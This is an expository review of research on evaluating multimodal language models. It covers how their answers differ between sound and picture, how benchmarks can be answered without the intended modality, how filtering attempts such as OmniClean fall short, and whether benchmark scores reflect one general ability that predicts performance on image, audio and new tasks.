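Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, looked for the source of the disagreement in three open models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5. They gave the models 1,350 general-knowledge items and 465 spatial items from XModBench, each once as sound and once as a picture, with the same question and lettered options. The two answers differed on 23% to 70% of the items, depending on the model and task.

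Cho and Park then read the activations just before the model gives a letter. They trained a simple classifier to find the directions in the activations that correspond to A, B, C and D. Three directions are enough to separate four letters, and Cho and Park call the space they span the answer subspace. The classifier could identify the model's chosen letter from this subspace 94% to 100% of the time, including on items where sound and picture led to different answers.

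With these three directions removed, the remaining activations predicted whether the two answers would differ with 65.9% to 72.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Within the answer subspace, accuracy was 49.5% to 64.5%. Two directions outside the answer subspace carried most of the predictive signal.

Cho and Park tested which directions affect behaviour by shifting the model's activations along them while it ran. A large shift in the answer subspace changed 89 to 100 of 100 answers. An equally large shift along the two predictive directions changed 0 to 6, no more than a shift in random directions. They also took 60 items per condition on which sound and picture had led to the same answer, and shifted the activations in the answer subspace for only one modality. The two answers then disagreed on 77% to 100% of the items, compared with 5% to 25% when both modalities were shifted.

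The last result is less surprising than it sounds. The answer subspace is defined as the part of the activations where the model's choice can be read, so changing it for one modality and not the other should produce two different answers. The change also had to be very large, 20 to 40 times the normal spread of the activations, to produce the effect reliably.

The more useful finding is that changing a signal that predicts disagreement had no effect on the answers, so the signal may only mark difficult or ambiguous items. Cho and Park acknowledge that they do not know what it represents. Their experiments also cannot show whether the answers differ because the model misperceived the recording or because it interpreted both versions correctly but reasoned about them differently. These problems need different fixes, and the spatial scores in XModBench suggest that misperception is common.

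### Questions that seem to need both picture and sound

Developers report scores on tests that combine video with its soundtrack, such as WorldSense, which the Qwen team still uses. A good score might mean that a model uses the two together, or that the picture alone was enough. *EvaOmni* (2026) reports that models could answer a considerable share of the questions in WorldSense, Daily-Omni and OmniVideoBench from the text, the sound or the video alone, though it attributes some of this to guessing.

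In *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), from the company StepFun, tried to remove questions that can be answered without sound. They gave 16,968 questions from nine benchmarks to Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, which takes images and text but no sound, and dropped every question it answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. The 8,551 remaining questions form a set called OmniClean.

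More than half of that set did not go through the filter. The researchers kept all 4,555 questions from AV-Odyssey because some of its answer options are sounds, which the vision model cannot process, and all 376 from a counting test because it was already small. Filtering cut the other seven benchmarks from 12,037 questions to 3,620. The table shows accuracy on these seven before and after filtering, for the vision model and for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which also receives the sound.

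| Benchmark | Questions | Vision model, no sound | Qwen3-Omni Instruct, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 1,197 → 237 | 54.6% → 1.8% | 57.7% → 31.2% |
| IntentBench | 2,689 → 660 | 57.4% → 20.2% | 57.4% → 32.5% |
| Video-Holmes | 1,837 → 885 | 44.7% → 33.0% | 42.4% → 40.9% |
| WorldSense | 3,172 → 875 | 40.6% → 1.9% | 43.8% → 23.8% |
| OmniBench | 1,142 → 417 | 35.7% → 3.2% | 48.3% → 33.0% |
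| UNO-Bench | 1,000 → 228 | 32.3% → 4.2% | 41.1% → 29.2% |
| OmniVideoBench | 1,000 → 318 | 29.3% → 2.1% | 38.5% → 32.9% |

On OmniBench, Qwen3-Omni fell from 48.29% to 32.97%. It would be easy to conclude that about a third of its score came from questions that did not need the sound. The filter is too blunt for that conclusion. A model that guesses blindly among four options gets at least one of 16 attempts right with a probability of

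1 − 0.75¹⁶ = 0.99

so it would remove 99% of four-option questions even if every one of them needed the sound. B-Clean, the filter for image questions, has the same weakness, but 16 attempts make it much worse.

Some questions survived only because the vision model tends to repeat the same wrong answer rather than guess at random. The surviving questions are therefore mostly ones whose picture and wording lead it to a wrong answer, and it scores 2% to 4% on five of the benchmarks, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Questions with a mistake in the answer key would also survive, because a model that gives the correct answer is marked wrong.

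The filtered scores are hard to interpret because Qwen3-Omni is from the same family as the vision model used for filtering and may share its wrong answers. The remaining questions could therefore be unusually hard for Qwen3-Omni. Before filtering, its reasoning version scored almost 12 points higher than the older Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on OmniBench. After filtering, both scored about 32%. The newer model's advantage may have come entirely from its vision, or the filter may have erased the advantage by keeping questions that Qwen3 models get wrong.

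On Video-Holmes, a test based on short suspense films, the vision model failed 16 times out of 16 on each of the 885 remaining questions, then got 33.0% of them right in a fresh run. That would be practically impossible if it had the same chance of success both times. The fresh run followed each benchmark's official settings, so something in the way it presented the questions probably made them easier. At least on this benchmark, the filter kept many questions that a model can answer without sound. Liu, Ma and colleagues claim only that OmniClean reduces visual shortcuts under one fixed procedure.

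In the unfiltered scores, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni beat the vision model, a reasoning model of about the same size, by 8 to 20 points on all seven benchmarks. The sound probably accounts for some of that lead, but the two models also differ in training. Running Qwen3-Omni without the soundtrack would control for that difference.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, in stages, which tests more directly whether separate skills combine. They first trained it on sound with text, images with text, video with text, and text alone, roughly the kind of pairs AnyGPT learned from. Its average on OmniClean rose only from 24.9% to 26.5%. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on a mixture where 72% of the questions had both sound and pictures, and the average rose to 31.4%. This suggests that skills learned in pairs with text do not combine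 well without further training. But the second stage changed the training method as well as the data, and the final model scored lower on OmniVideoBench than it had before training.

Adding a second source of information does not always help a model, even when the two sources agree. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave three Gemini models both the picture and the sound for each item. Compared with the picture alone, accuracy rose by 2.6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell by 5.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Small gains are expected when the sound mostly repeats what the picture shows. The fall suggests that a sound the model interprets poorly can interfere with its use of a picture it interprets well.

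### When picture and sound contradict each other

It is easier to tell which source a model used when the sources contradict each other than when they agree. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) starts from real videos, images and recordings and uses generative models to add the missing parts, producing about 3,400 questions of two types. In composition questions, the answer is spread over several sources. For example, a silent video might show someone washing vegetables and then chopping them while a voice begins, "First, chop the vegetables," and the model is asked which step the voice left out. In conflict questions, one source is wrong. In one video, a man riding a board down a sandy slope flips over because the nose of the board digs into the sand, while a voice claims that the front of the board snapped off. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated the voice's claim when asked for the cause.

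Models answer in their own words, and another model judges the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.2% overall, and the best open model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 44.0%. People scored 88.6%, but on a subset of 250 questions balanced by difficulty, so the 15-point gap between them and Gemini 3.1 Pro is approximate. A Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have made them easier for other Gemini models.

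Adding more sources did not always make conflicts harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.0% when a video conflicted with its soundtrack, and 85.6% on a group of questions that also had a still image, which could resolve the conflict. The way false information was presented also mattered. Ten open models averaged 61.6% on questions in which a spoken disclaimer marked some of the evidence as unreliable, but 5.5% on questions in which a voice confidently gave the wrong cause for an event in the video. To answer the second kind correctly, a model has to work out the cause from the video and reject what it hears.

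Mukherjee and colleagues classified 86% to 95% of the open models' failures as cases in which the model answered from one source and ignored the others. They also measured attention, the weights a model gives to different parts of its input. Three of the four models they could analyse gave around 90% of their attention to text. However, they measured this while the models were describing the sound and the image, so the figure is weak evidence of how the models resolved a conflict.

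Conflict tests show which source a model prefers, but a model with a strong preference may still use both sources well when they agree. People who trust a confident narrator can also miss what a video shows. The tests are stronger evidence against a shared ability when the model follows the wrong source even though the question makes clear which one counts. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) reports such a case with yes/no questions about sound. When the image and the recording suggested different answers, a model followed the image 56.6% of the time and the recording 42.8%. Training on every combination of matching and swapped images and sounds raised the rate of following the recording to 61.3%, while training with conflicts in only one direction raised it to 45.1%. *AVI-Bench* (2026) also found that models with promising scores on such questions remained vulnerable to contradictory signals.

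### Measuring the combination itself

Removing the sound or the picture from a test shows what each contributes alone, but not whether a model combines them. To test that, researchers would have to vary both independently. Suppose a video shows a ticket price of 4 or 5 euros, and a voice asks for two or three tickets. The four possible totals are 8, 10, 12 and 15 euros. A model given only the video or only the sound could narrow the total to two possibilities, so it would be right at most half the time.

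The same clips could also show how much accuracy a model loses when it combines what it sees and hears. Researchers would ask about the price and the number of tickets separately, and give the model both facts in writing to check its arithmetic. If a model reads the price correctly 95% of the time and hears the number correctly 90% of the time, it should get about 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%, of the totals right. A score near 86% would mean that the model combines the two sources well and would improve most from better hearing. A score of 60% would point to a failure in combining them, which the single-modality tests could not detect.

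Testing whether a model links modalities only through words requires different material from XModBench, where a model can name most of the things it is shown or played. A test could use exact timing, which is hard to put into words. For example, it could play a drum pattern and show four silent videos of drummers, one of whom is playing that pattern at that speed. People could match the sound to the video by following the beat. A model that turned the sound into a description, such as "fast drumming", would have trouble choosing between four fast drummers. The XModBench results slightly suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not rely only on words. It scored 54.4% on temporal tasks from sound to picture, while multiplying its two scores with text predicts 45.8%.

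Open models would allow a more controlled experiment. Researchers could invent 100 animals, train a model on photographs paired with their names and, separately, on calls paired with the same names, and then test whether it can match each call to the right photograph. ImageBind passed a similar test in which pictures were the link. If the model matched the invented animals well, text would have linked the two modalities, as Zhan and colleagues hoped. If it learned all the names from both sources but matched calls to photographs no better than chance, it would have two separate skills, and high scores on captioning and sound recognition would not reveal that.

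## Whether scores predict performance on other tasks

If one broad ability lay behind good scores on pictures, speech and music, a model with high scores should also do well on tasks it hasn't been tested on. But scores can correctly predict which of two models will do better on a new task without predicting how well either will do. For example, models that get 80% and 60% on a familiar test might get 20% and 10% on a new task. Statistical studies of benchmark scores mostly concern how models rank, and only tests on new tasks show how well models do on them.

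### How closely benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. A model that ranks high in coding therefore usually ranks high in maths too.

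Principal component analysis condenses such patterns into a few numbers. It looks for the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If k tests have equal spread and every pair correlates at r, the first component accounts for

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first principal component of twelve test scores holds 1/12 of the variance, or 8%, if the tests are unrelated, and 81% if every pair correlates at 0.79. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports nearly the same result for 96 versions of frontier models on twelve benchmarks, where the average correlation was 0.79 and the first component held 79.4% of the variance. A large general factor therefore means that the tests rank models alike, but does not explain why.

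Other studies also found one dominant factor. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance across twelve tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). It accounted for about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used more varied benchmarks. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the methods differ. Researchers also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a method for evaluating AI, notes that one study of language models found three abilities where another found one, and criticises such studies for using tests that cover too few aspects of intelligence.

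### Date, size and budget

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these scores. In a "deep" world, performance on many seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, so improving that ability improves results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers work separately on coding, maths and vision because customers want all three. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but only in the deep one would a high score be a good reason to expect success on a task that no developer had worked on.

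Release date alone can make unrelated skills look related. Newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods behind them, so most scores rise from year to year. If two tests have nothing in common except this trend, then

correlation between the tests = (correlation of test A with date) × (correlation of test B with date)

Two tests that each correlate with release date at 0.7 will correlate with each other at 0.49, even if their scores are unrelated among models released on the same day. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, a correlation of 0.71. If the individual tests correlate with release date about as strongly, the date alone could produce correlations of around 0.5 between them, compared with the observed 0.79.

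Zhu then removed the date trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis. The main factor's share of the tests' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain (95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points), and it was 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one version of each model. The adjustment also removes too much if a real general ability has been improving every year, because that improvement is part of the date trend. The main factor therefore seems to be partly a date effect, but the analysis doesn't show how large that part is.

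The number of parameters has a similar effect. Zhu reports that when *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted an older leaderboard for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, so Zhu used the date instead.

Scores may also reflect a developer's priorities. Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant, but it gave positive weights to tests of computer use and other multi-step work, and negative weights to VideoMME (questions about videos), VPCT (a visual test) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced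 maths.

### Do image scores form a factor of their own?

The large factor analyses provide little evidence on whether multimodal scores predict performance on other tasks, because they include few tests with pictures or sound. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only image benchmark in the collection, because too few models had a score on it. None of the other twelve benchmarks uses sound. The negative weights on VideoMME and VPCT may reflect a separate visual ability, but they could equally reflect one company's choices.

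In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) tested 45 open models on 13 tasks involving scanned pages, such as transcribing the text, summarising it and answering questions about tables. Scores on pairs of tasks had an average correlation of 0.66. This fell to 0.09 after they adjusted for each model's overall quality, and they concluded that the tasks measure separable skills.

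But the same drop would occur if a single general ability were all the tasks had in common. Individual models are better evidence for separate skills. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model specialised in reading text from images, scored 81.8 on transcription, second among all 45 models, but 19.7 on picking out names of people, places and other entities. Another specialist, dots.ocr, scored 75.6 on transcription but 0.3 on picking out names because it answered every request with a transcript of the page, so its transcription score did not predict whether it would follow an instruction.

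Parameter count explained 41% of the variation in the models' average scores, and model family explained 85%. Models in the same family share much of their training data and methods, so it is unsurprising that they perform similarly. Some of the family effect comes from the benchmark, since a Qwen model generated the reference answers and Qwen models did best where the scoring rewarded wording similar to those answers.

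Scores on different image tests can also be unrelated or negatively correlated. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) compares a set of visual tests designed for people with established model benchmarks. Models' scores on the human tests correlated at 0.02 with OCRBench-v2, which tests reading, and at −0.49 with MathVista, which tests maths with pictures. Such correlations depend heavily on which models have both scores, but they don't suggest that the tests measure a single visual ability.

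### Predicting image and audio scores from text

The best evidence on prediction comes from experiments that hold out part of the data. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of work-like tasks in turn, including GDPval, which rates professional work, and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 46% for information such as release date and size. Splitting the other scores into three factors raised the figure to 81%. Prediction was easier because the 96 model versions include several settings of the same model, and the other three work-like benchmarks stayed among the predictors. Even so, the average clearly carried information beyond the release date.

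Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, did something similar across modalities. They built more than 150 image-and-text models from 34 language models of seven families, always with the same vision encoder and the same training recipe. They condensed each language model's scores on text benchmarks into one number, S, and fitted

image accuracy = a × S + b × ln(amount of image training data) + c

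where b gets smaller as S grows, because stronger language models gain less from extra image data. The formula missed the average score on 35 image benchmarks by 1.3 points on average. Fitted to much smaller models, it came within 1.9 points for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.7 points for the chat version. It also worked reasonably well for whole model families that the researchers had left out of the fit.

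These predictions are impressive, but they were easier to make in this experiment than they would be in practice. Every model had the same vision encoder, so differences in image scores came mainly from the language model. An average over 35 tests is also much steadier than the score on any one of them. Some text benchmarks had negative weights, so higher scores on them lowered the predicted image score.

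Li and colleagues also compared 17 existing models whose vision components and training had not been matched in this way. The rank correlation between text and image scores was 0.79, but ten extra points on the text tests corresponded to only 2.3 extra points on the image tests. Part of the correlation may come from image-test questions that can be answered without the picture. The eight image benchmarks included AI2D and MMMU, and *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text scored 66.7% and 51.2% on them.

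In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 2,000 written questions about sound, such as what a kind of noise is like or which words rhyme. They then turned each one into an audio model by the same method, freezing the language model and the audio encoder and training only the connection between them. The table compares the scores on the written questions with the finished audio models' accuracy on two audio benchmarks.

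| Language model | Written questions about sound | MMAU, with audio | MMAR, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 86.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.1% | 66.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 62.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% | 66.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 61.7% | 53.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-4B | 70.0% | 61.0% | 44.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 69.1% | 56.9% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% | 56.4% | 47.7% |

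Across eight models, text-only results correlated with the audio scores at 0.71 to 0.82, but the two audio benchmarks correlated with each other at only 0.40. Some of the text-only results came from answering the audio questions using written descriptions of the recordings. If the audio scores reflected an ability to listen, the two audio benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with the text-only results. Lu and colleagues think their models had too little training on music and everyday sounds, so rankings changed with the mix of questions. The pattern could also be chance, because with only eight models the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86.

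The written questions may also predict audio scores because the audio tests partly measure the same knowledge. Foo and colleagues found that audio models keep most of their accuracy without the recording on benchmarks including MMAU and MMAR.

*AVI-Bench* gives some evidence that scores on one task predict scores on others when the tasks combine sound and vision. Across 28 models, those that recognised objects and sounds well also tended to understand and reason about them well. Most of the models did better on tasks that relied on vision than on tasks that relied on sound, so a single overall score would have overstated their ability with sound.

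### Basic properties of sound

*SonicBench* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve physical properties of sound, including pitch, loudness, tempo, direction and reverberation, whereas most audio benchmarks test understanding of what a sound means. Its 2,400 questions have two options each. Half are about one clip, such as whether its pitch is high or low, and half compare two clips, such as which is louder. The researchers made the differences much larger than the smallest that people can hear.

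Many of the 36 systems tested scored near the 50% expected from guessing, although such models handle questions about speech and meaning well. People usually find comparisons easier than absolute judgements, but the models showed no such advantage, and longer reasoning barely helped. Models that take in several modalities scored highest as a group. Good scores on ordinary audio benchmarks would therefore have been a poor guide to how well most systems could hear the differences tested.

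Sun and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the output of the models' audio encoders, and these classifiers identified the properties with at least 60% accuracy. They concluded that the information reaches the model but the later stages fail to use it. That is plausible, and Peng and Nuchged found the same for tone of voice. But 60% is only ten points above guessing, and the classifiers had trained on the task while the models had not, so weak encoders could be part of the problem.

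### Choosing what kind of answer to give

Ordinary benchmarks for multimodal models nearly always specify the form of the answer. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) leaves that choice to the model. Its 893 requests combine up to three types of input with up to three types of output, drawn from text, images, audio, video and documents. Each request makes the right type of output clear without naming it outright.

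Five frontier models scored between 15.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 34.9 (GPT-5.4) out of 100. This is the Modality Presence Score, which measures only whether a model returned the right kinds of output, and gives no credit or penalty for the content. For each request,

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the returned kinds that the request called for, and recall is the share of the required kinds that the model returned. A model that always answers in text would score as follows on three of the requests, on a scale of 0 to 100:

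| Request | Required output | Score for a text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Talk the user through an omelette recipe | Audio | 0 |
| Explain plate tectonics with a diagram and a simulation | Text, image, video | 50 |
| Give a cookie recipe with a tutorial video | Text, video | 67 |

The models mostly failed by leaving something out. Most defaulted to text even when the request clearly called for another kind of output, and audio was the hardest to get. The researchers had also prepared a second score for content quality, but the models returned too little content for it to be informative.

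A low score is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a task, because a model that cannot produce sound will fail any task that requires it, however well it understands the request. When the researchers gave three models tools for making images, audio and video, the models produced gradable results for 71% of the required outputs. An AI judge using written criteria agreed with human graders on 70.8% of the outputs, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

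The result matters more for people who choose a model by its published scores. Patel and colleagues found no benchmark in recent release reports that required output across modalities, so a user could not have learned from those reports that a model asked for a spoken recipe would probably reply in text.

### Drawing and seeing

Some models can both answer questions about images and generate them. If one visual ability served both purposes, learning to draw might improve seeing. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, tested this on about 3,000 items in seven categories, with more than 30 models. They paired models that generate images with the model each one grew out of, which could only understand them, and measured

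gain = score of the model that also generates images − score of its base model

This comparison removes most of the differences between developers that complicate the factor analyses. Scores generally fell. Wen and colleagues had chosen tasks on which drawing could be expected to help, such as geometry problems that become easier with an extra line, so the loss is stronger evidence against a shared ability than a loss on arbitrary tasks would be. A wrong drawing can mislead the model that made it, and asking a model to draw before answering usually lowered its score further, even though the researchers counted the better of two ways of doing so.

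Performance did improve on some tasks, mainly those involving spatial relations, visual illusions and multi-step puzzles. These gains are the best evidence in the study that the two skills can support each other. The losses may not be due to image generation, because further training of any kind can damage what a model has already learned. A control model given the same amount of extra training without image generation would show how much of the loss came from the extra training itself.

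Models with the same base tended to gain and lose on the same tasks, while models that shared only a design were much less alike. Like the family effect in the document tests, this suggests that a model's scores predict the performance of closely related models better than that of unrelated ones.

### Predictions made in advance

To test the deep and contingent worlds, Epoch AI proposes taking a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no items in any model's training data, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. It sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose training data is secret. Benchmarks that the best models fail also get more attention than others, so the known examples are not a fair sample.

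Drawing tasks at random would avoid the second obstacle. People who use images, speech and music at work could list several hundred things they need done, and researchers would draw fifty of them. Before testing any models on these tasks, the researchers would publish predictions of how each of a few dozen models would perform. The models would all have been released within a few months of one another, so that release date could not explain the accuracy of the predictions. One set of predictions would be based on size and developer, one on text scores, and one on text, image and audio scores together.

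If image and audio scores predicted performance on the fifty tasks clearly better than text scores alone, the image and audio tests would be measuring something beyond language ability. If text scores predicted it just as well, the multimodal tests would add little for this purpose. People should do the same tasks, to show whether the top-ranked models do them well. The tasks should also include difficult conditions, since models that beat a transcription pipeline on clean speech did worse than it on noisy speech.

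Li and colleagues varied the language model and kept the vision encoder fixed. A smaller experiment could show how much image scores depend on the language model. Researchers could combine eight language models with four vision encoders of different quality, train all 32 combinations with the same recipe, and compare how much the scores change with the language model and with the encoder. If a better encoder hardly raised the scores, the image benchmarks would mostly be measuring language ability. If it raised them about as much as a better language model did, text scores alone would not reliably predict a model's visual ability.
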